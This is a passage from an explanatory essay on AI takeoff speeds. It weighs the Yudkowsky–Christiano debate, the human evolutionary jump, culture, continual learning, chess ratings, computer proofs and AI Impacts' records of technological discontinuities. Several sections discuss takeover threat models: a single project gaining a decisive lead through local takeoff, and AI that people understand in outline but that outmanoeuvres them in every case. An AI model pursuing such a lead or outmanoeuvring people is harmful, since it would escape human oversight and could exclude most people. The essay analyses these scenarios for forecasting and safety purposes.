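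He also argues that the human jump can only raise the odds that progress in intelligence is naturally jumpy, rather than naturally smooth, by a limited amount. Suppose someone thinks that, if progress is smooth, there is a probability p that Christiano's story about selection is right and a jump like the human one happens anyway. The human jump then had a probability of at least p if progress is smooth, and of at most 1 if it is jumpy. By Bayes's rule, learning about the jump can multiply the odds in favour of "jumpy" by no more than 1/p. The table applies this to a person who starts out 20% confident that progress is jumpy.

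| Prior probability of Christiano's story (p) | Largest possible change in the odds | Highest confidence in "jumpy" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | × 1.25 | 24% |
| 50% | × 2 | 33% |
| 10% | × 10 | 71% |

The human case is therefore weak evidence for a jump in AI if the story was plausible from the start, but it may be strong evidence otherwise. Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away the few awkward pieces of evidence often deserve a low prior probability. Neither he nor Christiano estimated that probability for this story.

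AI Impacts goes further and questions whether humans stood out at all in what natural selection was favouring, which it describes as the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. It argues that humans may not have exceeded earlier hominids (extinct members of the human family) in this ability by more than those hominids exceeded other animals. If so, it should be possible to build minds with chimpanzee-sized brains and weaker forms of human-like skills.

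The spread of early humans is a rough check on this. Before anyone farmed, people had reached every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees lived only in Africa, so humans were already much more successful as animals. But *Homo erectus*, whose brain was between a chimpanzee's and a modern human's in size, reached East Asia well over a million years ago. That looks more like gradual success than a single leap, and it supports part of what AI Impacts suggests.

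### Yudkowsky's reply

In 2021 Yudkowsky answered that Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently from humans, but no reason to expect it to develop smoothly. Natural selection works by small changes, and some series of them led from a narrow mind to a very general one. Those changes are possible whatever natural selection was favouring at the time, and AI developers might make similar ones.

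*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a related argument by picturing all possible designs for a mind as a landscape, where higher ground means greater intelligence. Natural selection moves through it in short steps. So does gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making many small adjustments. If short steps led to a rapid climb, the landscape must have cliffs. A search that always takes the steepest way up is more likely to reach a cliff than one heading somewhere else, so on this view, selecting directly for intelligence could make jumps more likely.

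A commenter defended Christiano by suggesting that natural selection may not have consistently favored intelligence until it became useful, and then improved it gradually but fairly quickly. The fossil record fits gradual growth in brain size, since the change per generation was too small to notice. It can't rule out a sudden jump in ability, because a slightly larger brain might have been able to do something entirely new.

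Yudkowsky also disputed the assumption that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10% of the impact. He asked for an example of a firm that had nearly all of Amazon's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth a tenth as much, or of a digital currency that came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth as many payments. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, added little to existing techniques but broke the trend in performance.

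The business examples are weaker evidence than they seem. A shop with 95% of Amazon's ideas could be very good and still stay small because most customers prefer Amazon. Without Amazon, it might be huge. Yudkowsky concedes that whole industries sometimes make money before they reach their most advanced technology, even when no single firm came close to the eventual winner.

Chimpanzees are a better example, because they wouldn't build spacecraft even without competition from humans. However, they are cousins of humans, not an earlier version. *Homo erectus* had most of the human design and probably had well over 10% of the impact of the first modern humans, who also had no farms or cities. The contrast with chimpanzees looks so extreme partly because the species in between are extinct, and partly because today's humans have 300,000 years of accumulated knowledge.

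The two also disagreed about what human history implies for speed. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which Yudkowsky called an eyeblink in evolutionary time. He suggested that the same transition might take a month in AI development. Ten thousand years is a six-hundredth of the time since the split from chimpanzees, and the same fraction of the 70 years of AI research is about six weeks, roughly matching his figure. Using the 500 million years of animal life instead gives half a day, and the human case gives no reason to prefer either comparison.

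Christiano prefers to compare rates directly. He argued that cultural change must have overtaken genetic change when the two were about equally fast. Likewise, AI systems should overtake human researchers when the two are about equally productive, and he expected AI's impact to be doubling roughly every year at that point. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Nobody can date that moment, but that doesn't show it never happened.

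### Why other animals have so little culture

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the inference from evolution to AI because of culture's role in the human gains. Ngo also focuses on culture, but he thinks the inference may still hold. Christiano thinks other animals lack advanced culture mainly because natural selection didn't favour it. Ngo considers this explanation and two others, and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

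| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What would follow for AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is of little use without human-level general and social skills | 40% | Its usefulness could rise abruptly once those skills exist |
| It would be useful, but selection doesn't favour it directly | 45% | Developers who select for usefulness could get it early, as Christiano expects |
| It is too complex to evolve without human-level general and social skills | 15% | Developers could add important skills quickly once others are in place |

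Two of the three explanations fit a jump, and Ngo gives them 55% between them. He calls his numbers very rough, and one of them is especially hard to judge. Infants learn language remarkably well, for example, but nobody knows how much that ability depended on earlier improvements in general thinking.

Even if selection did miss something simple in animals, AI developers could make the same kind of mistake. Ngo gives the example of AI researchers dismissing neural networks, now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the critical book *Perceptrons* in 1969. He gives only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. If they overlook one for years while computers get faster, its discovery could have a much larger effect than it would have had earlier. This assumes the new idea works better with more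 computing power, which Ngo thinks is increasingly the case.

AI Impacts doubts that extra hardware alone would cause a jump, because developers would already have added a lot of it if doing so brought unusually large gains. This answers the simplest argument from brain size, but it doesn't rule out Ngo's case, because a new idea could suddenly make existing hardware much more valuable.

One reader combined two of Ngo's estimates. Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes could have given animals culture, and a 30% chance that developers will not overlook similar changes in AI. Christiano's objection requires both, so if they are independent, it has a 15% chance of succeeding. Ngo replied that he had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. His post was a reply to a reply to an argument from one example, and at each further level he was less sure that the debate was still about the right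 thing. An 85% chance that the objection fails would not mean an 85% chance of a jump, because the human case could still be weak evidence for other reasons.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought Ngo was asking the wrong question. In a comment thread under the post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, he argued that what developers select for is important, and that it matters little whether they are more skilful than natural selection. He imagined studying physics for years and then taking up abstract algebra, a branch of mathematics, to understand relativity. Because he knew physics, he would learn algebra much faster than most beginners. His ability in algebra would jump suddenly, while his ability in physics would have grown steadily. It would be strange to explain the jump by saying that he had overlooked algebra, since he had been trying to learn physics.

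Shah would expect gradual progress even from developers as clumsy as natural selection, provided they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness. He also suspected that more skilled developers make jumps more likely, because deep understanding can produce jumps like nuclear weapons. Ngo answered that culture does eventually help animals survive and reproduce, so one can equally well say that natural selection was selecting for survival and reproduction as usual, but doing it badly. Shah asked whether a single monkey with a slight gift for culture would have more offspring. If it wouldn't, natural selection wasn't favouring culture in monkeys, however useful culture might have become later.

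Shah's answer assumes that developers select for what matters. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* doubts this, because nobody can measure intelligence directly and developers rely on scores in narrow tasks. Ngo worries that they will train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader skills follow. GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict text, and its ability to translate or answer questions was a by-product. Christiano accepts that a skill can start to matter suddenly within a single training run, but he denies that anything similar happens to the field as a whole, since researchers and companies keep choosing which systems to develop further. His reply is good as long as they can see what a system is useful for before they build a much larger one.

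### Where the two sides part

A thought experiment from Ngo clarifies the disagreement. In it, somebody breeds monkeys over many generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than humans did, at least if the breeder could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that their path would be about as abrupt as the human one.

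Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept that fairly small genetic changes led to an enormous gain in power. They disagree about the fourth premise of Yudkowsky's argument, that the gain was abrupt because of how minds work. Yudkowsky thinks minds between a chimpanzee's and a human's would have been of little use for science even if something had selected for scientific ability. Christiano thinks intermediate minds that were useful for science were possible all along, but natural selection never favoured them. Fossils and genes can't settle this, because they show only what happened under selection for survival and reproduction.

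AI development is closer to Ngo's experiment, since developers do select for usefulness. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in September 2021, OpenAI had recently released Codex, a language model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought Codex was surprisingly capable when it appeared, and he expected more jumps. Christiano called it a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but not yet useful. He predicted that coding assistants would be poor at first, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming well before any takeoff. In June 2022 the software company GitHub began to charge $10 a month for Copilot, an assistant based on Codex.

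Yudkowsky said in the debate that GPT-3 was neither as smart nor as deeply general as a chimpanzee. If that is right, developers made something commercially valuable out of an AI that was less smart and less general than an animal that can't do office work. Christiano's objection predicts this, and it counts against the view that AI would be as useless as a chimpanzee until it came close to human ability.

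It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's premise, though. He argued that gradient descent can absorb shallow patterns from far more data than any animal sees, and so reach some human abilities by another route. A more general kind of mind might still be possible, and discovering it could still cause a jump. He had considered a similar possibility in 2013, writing that if engineers reached the level of *Homo erectus* and then got stuck for decades, he would conclude that they had matched its performance without building anything like it, using an approach that didn't lead to human abilities.

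No agreed test separates shallow patterns from deep generality, which is a problem for this defence. In 2021 Yudkowsky judged language models to be shallow because they did well where huge datasets existed and didn't generalise much beyond them. The more language models can do without such data, the less reason there is to think they lack a separate ingredient.

Commercial success is also an imperfect measure, because people make up for what an AI system can't do. A programmer can accept the good half of an assistant's suggestions and delete the rest. As Ngo notes, a wild animal has no such help and must be competent at everything it needs to do to survive. Sales could therefore rise smoothly while the system's ability to work alone stayed close to zero, and that ability might then appear suddenly when the last gaps closed. Christiano expects that people will be adding only modestly to the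 output by that point, so removing them would make little difference. Yudkowsky thinks this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how programs came to play Go without people.

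## Whether gains from language and culture can be repeated

The human gain could have been abrupt and still be a poor guide to AI if it was a *one-time gain*, which comes from crossing a threshold that a species can't cross again. Vinding thinks most of the difference between chimpanzees and people today came from such gains.

### Steps from zero to one

Vinding names two such steps. People acquired symbolic language, which lets them discuss things as remote as the early history of life or the limits of space travel. They also began to improve on their ancestors' inventions, while chimpanzees use sticks and stones without building on earlier designs. People went from having no memory outside their heads to having libraries and hard disks, and from using only the energy in their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year.

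People can add to all this, but Vinding regards the additions as more of the same. Physicists already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so even a superhuman AI could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists have explained the history of life by natural selection, and nobody can make that discovery a second time.

The planets fit Vinding's argument because so little remains to improve, but medicine fits it less well. Biologists can describe ageing in detail but can't stop it, and a treatment that stopped it would probably matter more to most people than the first theory of ageing.

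Whether people are starting from zero also depends on how one describes the ability. If it is storing information outside the head, a data centre only does on a larger scale what libraries already do. But people are still at zero if the ability is copying a trained mind, because a physicist's children have to learn physics from the beginning. Vinding gives a good reason not to expect a second invention of language, but his argument doesn't exclude other abilities that no human has yet.

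### Whether people could understand a more capable mind

Vinding also concludes that AI can't be as baffling to people as politics is to a chimpanzee. He quotes Hanson's reply to a claim that people will understand future machines no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson thought goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people can and also have computer science, neuroscience and other sciences of mind, so they could learn a great deal about minds much more capable than their own. *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998), an email to a discussion list, argues that enough people with enough time could understand nearly anything important. Hanson expected predictions to blur into many possibilities, as they usually do, but saw no reason to stop making them.

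Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, gives the example of a computer built from an entire solar system. People can already calculate how much computing it could do before its star dies. They know that its messages to a similar computer around another star could travel no faster than light. Game theory and evolutionary theory suggest how programs inside it would compete for its finite resources.

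Knowledge this general leaves out the details. Someone who knows the rules of chess and roughly how a chess program works can predict that the program will win, but not which move it will play next, and that knowledge doesn't help them beat it. Hanson and Naam make it hard to believe in a wholly incomprehensible AI, but an AI that people understood in outline could still outmanoeuvre them in every particular case.

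The physicist David Deutsch thinks human explanation is already universal, so no AI or alien could grasp a concept that people are inherently unable to grasp. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that a brain can run any program a computer can run, apart from limits on speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He says his argument would hold even if the brain had a special structure for mathematical insight or love, because a device that computed the same signals could do the same job.

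Patel objected that 21% to 24% of Americans fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey and can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip, so it's hard to imagine them inventing an algorithm for quantum computers. Deutsch replied that so many people can't all have defective brains. He said they lack a set of concepts, much as someone might never learn Mandarin because they never want to badly enough. Patel then cited the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart, which suggest that inherited differences between brains matter too. Deutsch thought some unmeasured similarity in how families treat such twins might explain the scores.

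Even if Deutsch is right about this, AI and people could have the same range in principle and still differ as much in practice as people and apes do. In another answer, he guesses that somebody could give an ape a fully human mind by rewiring its neurons, even though an ape has less memory. If that guess is correct, apes already have good enough hardware for explaining the world but are still far more limited than people.

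Yudkowsky makes a related objection, that a person could simulate a smarter mind without understanding what it understands. He traces the idea of universality to a result in computer science, that a simple machine with enough time and memory can simulate any other computer. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" extends this to minds, so any mind at the human level can think anything thinkable and no superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky imagines an immortal person who never gets bored but can't learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. By following simple rules on an endless paper tape, this person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann doing linear algebra, but still wouldn't understand it, because nothing in their own brain would represent the ideas in a usable form.

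A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, gives a more everyday example. As a small child, the commenter could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, but wouldn't have known what they were for or been able to work the rules out again after forgetting them. The commenter accepts that a person could come to understand anything if new hardware merged gradually with their brain, but says that person couldn't explain it to their former self. Deutsch's universality therefore applies to what people might become, and gives little reassurance to people who stay as they are.

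Deutsch also doesn't think good answers are enough for general intelligence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his view that human thinking is mainly about choosing what to care about, not turning prompts into output. By this standard, an AI could be far better than people at solving the problems they give it and still not be a general intelligence.

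### Thresholds that may still be ahead

Yudkowsky agrees that one-time gains exist. In a sense every invention is one, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. But he doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important thresholds. For example, humans can't move their minds onto new hardware, rewrite their own design, or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error.

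But he takes the opposing case seriously, because it affects how much AI could gain from better algorithms. He compares the problem to working out how much of a portfolio's return came from shares and how much from bonds. If the shares contributed more, the bonds must have contributed less. Likewise, the more we credit large populations and writing for human power, the less we can credit better individual brains.

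He considers the case for communication through a series of objections and replies. One objection is that communication and intelligence might be inseparable here, since chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra after a million years even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. The reply is that speech and writing still changed how thinking accumulates across people and centuries, and if that was a threshold, a more intelligent brain can't cross it again. But humans may be only 1% of the way past it. Thousands of copies of Einstein who could read each other's thoughts would communicate far better than any people do.

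The next reply is that passing on the first 1% of people's thinking may bring most of the benefit. A simple model illustrates this by assuming that a civilisation is only as powerful as the largest amount of thinking it can combine, measured in lifetimes. If people pass on nothing, that amount is one lifetime, however many people there are. If they pass on some of their thinking, it is the population multiplied by the share they pass on.

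| Population | Share passed on | Thinking combined, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | 99 million |

If a hundred million people go from passing on nothing they learn to passing on 1% of it, the knowledge available to each person is multiplied by a million. Going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only 99. A thousand people who pass on 1% have more knowledge available to them than a hundred million who pass on nothing, but even if the thousand passed on everything, they would have less than a hundred million who pass on 1%.

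A further 99-fold increase would still be enormous, and that figure is for a fixed population. AI systems could also multiply. A billion copies that passed on 99% of their thinking would combine 990 times as much as the hundred million people who pass on 1%. So the first gain from language and culture could be by far the largest in history and still leave room for another that people would find overwhelming.

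Yudkowsky has doubts about the model because its conclusions would be less clear with a little noise or inefficiency in how thinking adds up. He also asks why the printing press, which only improved communication, seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. The comparison is suggestive, but the press arrived when people already had thousands of years of knowledge to print, and the industrial revolution had other causes too.

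Yudkowsky finds it harder to argue that humans have passed a threshold of generality and have little left to gain. Chimpanzees can't represent the number thirty-seven, but many people who can represent it have tried and failed to learn linear algebra. A mind that could quickly give itself a suitable way of representing any problem would be more general than any human. Greater generality would bring little only if people could already understand nearly everything worth exploiting in the physical world. Yudkowsky admits that human-level abstraction seems sufficient for every future technology people can now imagine. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and people are unlikely to imagine technologies that require more abstraction than they are capable of.

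The combined argument against a second leap holds only if all the large thresholds lie in the past. Records of past growth can't show this, as Yudkowsky himself says, nor can they rule it out. His list of missing abilities makes further thresholds plausible but doesn't show how large a gain any of them would bring.

### What animals lose when they die

In 2023, Pope gave a more specific explanation of the human gain. In most species, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Culture reduced this loss by letting people pass on some of what they had learned.

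If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one adjustment to the species. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This estimate treats a brain's adjustment as equal to a step of natural selection, although Pope thinks the brain probably gains more information from each adjustment.

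In this account, brains improved smoothly the whole time, but the improvements added little to the species' power until culture could preserve what brains learned. Progress then sped up enormously.

To repeat the gains from language and culture, AI developers would have to train millions of models from scratch, let each learn for billions of steps, delete them all, and then make one small change to the design. In practice they use most of their computing power to train one large model, which keeps what it learned. Researchers have tried methods with an inner and an outer stage of learning. In one of these, the inner stage used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer stage, but later researchers removed almost all of the inner stage and got about the same performance. Pope argues that AI developers can learn almost nothing from evolution's example, just as other carmakers could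 learn almost nothing from a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps.

Developers waste some computing power when they train a new model without reusing earlier work. But each leading model takes much more computing power to train than the last. If every model uses *r* times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/(*r* − 1) times as much as the latest. At *r* = 10 that is a ninth, and at *r* = 3 it is a half. Perfect reuse would add only 11% or 50% to the computing power behind the latest model, far less than a factor of 100,000.

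One reader of Pope's essay suggested that a newer training method looks more like evolution. Developers let a model reason at length about a hard problem, then adjust the model according to whether its answer was right, so a long stretch of thinking may produce only one small correction. Another reader replied that training can also draw on the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps what it knew before it started the problem, while a newborn animal has to begin again.

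Pope's explanation doesn't show why only humans so completely avoided losing learned knowledge at death. Some change in the brain, possibly a small one, must have made this possible. Yudkowsky could accept everything Pope says about death and still expect a small change to remove some other large obstacle in AI. Pope's argument requires that no other obstacle of similar size exists, but his comparison of training methods doesn't cover everything that happens to a model after training.

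Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems do AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. An AI might, for instance, get better at bioengineering by gathering and analysing biological data much faster than human scientists. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of culture. To master a new field, an AI would need new data from that field, just as scientists need experiments.

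### Learning shared across many copies

A trained model can lose what it has learned, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. While working for a firm, it may discover how the firm's accounts relate to each other, or which fixes for a fault don't work. If its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, this knowledge exists only in the record of that session. It won't reach other copies or later models unless somebody saves the record and gives it to them or trains them on it.

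Continual learning would let a model keep learning while people use it. A major difficulty is that new knowledge tends to overwrite old knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on unrelated questions. After ordinary retraining, its score on those questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the small parts of its memory that the new facts used most, the model learned the facts equally well, but its score fell by only 11%.

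Another approach is to have the model write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write notes on a passage, then trained it on them. The model answered 47% of questions about the passage from memory, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones. Both experiments tested learning facts from text, which is much easier than learning a job from months of experience.

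Such learning would be far more valuable if copies of an AI shared it. If a million copies worked for a day and combined what they learned, each would gain more than 2,700 years of experience. Human organisations can't do this, because people have to teach each other through speech, writing and practice. In practice the gain would be smaller, since many copies would learn the same things and some lessons from one firm would be wrong for another.

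Saving what AI models learn in use would probably be a smaller step than the one Pope describes. Animals without culture passed on almost nothing they learned, while AI developers can already save useful records and train the next model on them. In the simple model of communication, this is closer to going from passing on 1% of what is learned to 99% than from nothing to 1%. Computing power also sets a rough limit. If a developer used as much of it to run a model as to train it, saving everything the model learned in use would at most double the total computing power that went into the model.

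That limit could be misleading, because some knowledge is worth far more than the computing power used to get it. A model used in a factory for a year may learn things that no amount of extra training on public text would supply. Continual learning therefore looks like a threshold that AI has yet to cross. How abrupt the change would be depends on whether researchers reduce forgetting gradually, as these partial successes suggest, or find one method that suddenly makes it negligible.

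### How much room there is above humans in chess

Vinding uses chess to argue against the idea that all humans are crowded together near the bottom of the range of possible minds. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. A beginner may have a rating of 300, an expert has at least 2000, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest of any human. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3600, which would put Carlsen about 2600 points above a beginner and about 700 below perfection.

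The history of computer chess also suggests that human ability spans a wide range. Computers first beat a novice in the 1950s and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In between, their computing power grew a millionfold and their software improved.

By 2025, the volunteers who compile the Computer Chess Rating Lists had rated the strongest versions of the program Stockfish a little above the supposed ceiling of 3600 in slower games, and higher in fast ones. But these ratings come from games between programs, while Carlsen's comes from games between people. Elo ratings measure only differences within a group of players, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any predictions. Since the two groups rarely play each other, a program rated 3650 hasn't necessarily passed a ceiling of 3600 on Carlsen's scale.

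Draws also make high chess ratings hard to interpret. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who avoids serious mistakes. Two programs might have nearly equal ratings even though one calculates much further ahead. Science and business have no such limit, so extra ability might keep producing gains there.

Even a 718-point gap is large in practice, however wide the human range looks on a chart. A player who is *d* points weaker has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, so Carlsen would be expected to score about 1.6 points in 100 games against a perfect player.

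How long AI takes to cross the human range also varies a lot between fields. Chess took four decades, but in mathematics, language models went from failing many primary-school word problems in 2021 to gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, in 2025. Chess shows that being slightly better than an expert can be close to being as good as possible, but not how close the two are in other fields.

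### What computer proofs show about comprehension

Mathematics offers a more direct test of whether people can follow a machine's discovery that they couldn't make themselves. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three simple equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logical statements. Alfred Tarski and other mathematicians failed to settle the question. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found a proof after about eight days of searching, which he reported in *Solution of the Robbins Problem* (1997). Bernd Dahn reworked the proof in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1998) to make it easier for people to follow.

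A proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody understands why the argument works. The four-colour theorem, for example, says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through nearly 2,000 cases. Neil Robertson and colleagues cut the list to 633 in 1997, and Georges Gonthier confirmed the whole argument with a proof checker in 2005. Mathematicians understand why the list of cases is enough, but nobody can hold all the cases in mind, so they rely on the computer for that part of the proof.

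Simplifying or strengthening a proof requires more. To replace a clumsy step with a better one, a mathematician has to see what the step is for, and to prove a stronger result, they have to see which assumptions the argument needs. A commenter on Deutsch describes understanding in a similar way, as including the ability to transform an idea and fit it into a wider picture. By that test, Dahn understood a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for about sixty years, while no chimpanzee can understand a human proof.

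The Robbins problem therefore suggests that people can understand what they couldn't discover, which supports Hanson's view that enough people with enough time can follow. But it is an easy test of that view, because EQP could only search through equations and its proof was short enough to check by hand. Language models learn mathematics from human writing, so their proofs should mostly use human concepts too. A later system might develop its own concepts over thousands of pages, and people might then be able to check its theorems without understanding them.

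Checking a computer's work can also take people years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues finished a complete computer check in 2014. In pure mathematics people can catch up later, but they may not have time to if an AI is designing a weapon or running a company that competes with theirs.

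### What a collective origin means for local takeoff

Vinding thinks the chimpanzee comparison leads people to expect too much from a single clever machine. If human power came from many brains sharing knowledge over thousands of years, then one project couldn't overtake the world just by building a better brain. He therefore doubts that a sudden local takeoff will happen, and thinks economic growth and institutions deserve more attention than one all-important AI.

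Suppose a project does 1% of the world's AI research, reads everyone else's results and publishes none of its own. Its rivals can still use 99 of every 100 discoveries it can use, so secrecy hardly helps. But if its AI systems did half of the world's research, its rivals could use only 50 of every 100, and its lead would grow quickly. When gains come from many minds sharing discoveries, local takeoff is hard for a small project, but less hard for one that can run a large research community on its own computers.

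In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson lists conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead. Leads shrink when competitors can copy each other, use common standards or depend on each other's products. They grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when early success brings more resources. He notes that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry left much smaller gaps between competitors. He attributes the smaller gaps mainly to information becoming easier to copy, which he expects to limit future leads too. Yudkowsky accepts the list but adds the speed at which a competitor can turn its output into better tools for itself. He thinks this difference in speed explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's computer laboratory didn't.

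Yudkowsky later compared countries with species to show why copying matters. In 2013 China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, partly because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, so they fell further behind. Vinding is right that the human takeover was collective and not the work of a single brain, but that doesn't make it a model of a shared takeoff, because chimpanzees got none of the benefit.

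Gains from AI could stay with one developer or spread to others. Developers might keep their methods secret, or build systems so different that one can't use another's improvements. A seven-day lead could then be decisive if progress sped up enough at the end. Or systems might be similar enough to trade skills and code, and each developer might earn more by selling an improvement than by hiding it. Yudkowsky leans towards a local takeoff because he expects very large returns to self-improvement. The faster progress of open-source chess programs, whose developers share their methods, moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

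A large group isn't always stronger than one well-organised mind. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from young chess stars. They played far better than their best individual members could, and Kasparov said he had never worked so hard on a game, but he won after 62 moves. He could think through the whole position by himself, while his opponents had to persuade each other. A group of AI copies that could exchange thoughts directly might combine the abilities of a large group with the coordination of a single mind.

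Human brains can't download new skills, so people may be poor trading partners even if AI systems share everything with each other. Yudkowsky compares people to a country that can stay poor while its neighbours grow rich because its laws keep out foreign investment. A takeoff spread across thousands of firms and millions of AI systems would be global by the usual definition, but it could still exclude most people.

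## How often technologies and AI abilities jump

Evolution produced only one species with science and industry, so we can't use that case to estimate how often progress jumps, but technology provides many more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected records of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies and looked for breaks in the trends.

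### Turning a jump into years

The researchers started with an invention that looked sudden and chose a measure it might have improved, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. They gathered past figures, decided whether a straight line or an exponential curve fitted better, and compared each new record with what the trend predicted. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

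The researchers classed a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years as moderate and a longer one as large. They called a discontinuity robust only if the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

A technology can jump far beyond its past trend, as nuclear weapons did. Explosives are usually measured by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match the power of one kilogram of the explosive. According to Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020), explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945.

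If the old trend was exponential, explosives doubled in strength every 500 years, so going from a strength of 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 11 more doublings, or 5,600 years. If the old trend was linear, strength rose by 1.5 units per thousand years, and the same increase would have taken three million years. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years, which is close to the exponential figure.

### What the search found

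AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a hundred years' worth. Many of these jumps were in patchy old records that leave the underlying trend uncertain. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Date | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
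|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
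| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

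Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump of this kind. Trends averaged one per thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade, although long, poorly documented early periods lower that figure. Large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend, so most progress came in smaller steps.

Several famous inventions produced no jump of even ten years. Penicillin didn't break the trend in American deaths from syphilis, and particle accelerators and long-distance cables had no such jump either. In AI, the rating of the best chess program had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition had none in 2012 either, when a neural network called AlexNet won the main contest by a wide margin, but AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

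Some inventions did more to speed up later progress than to cause an immediate jump. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The number of books in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

### What the count leaves out

These figures are better as an upper limit than as a base rate, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A random sample of technologies would probably contain fewer. But AI Impacts covered only part of the history of some trends, so it may have missed some jumps.

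The size of a jump also depends heavily on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, and for those there was no jump. Nuclear weapons gave far more explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

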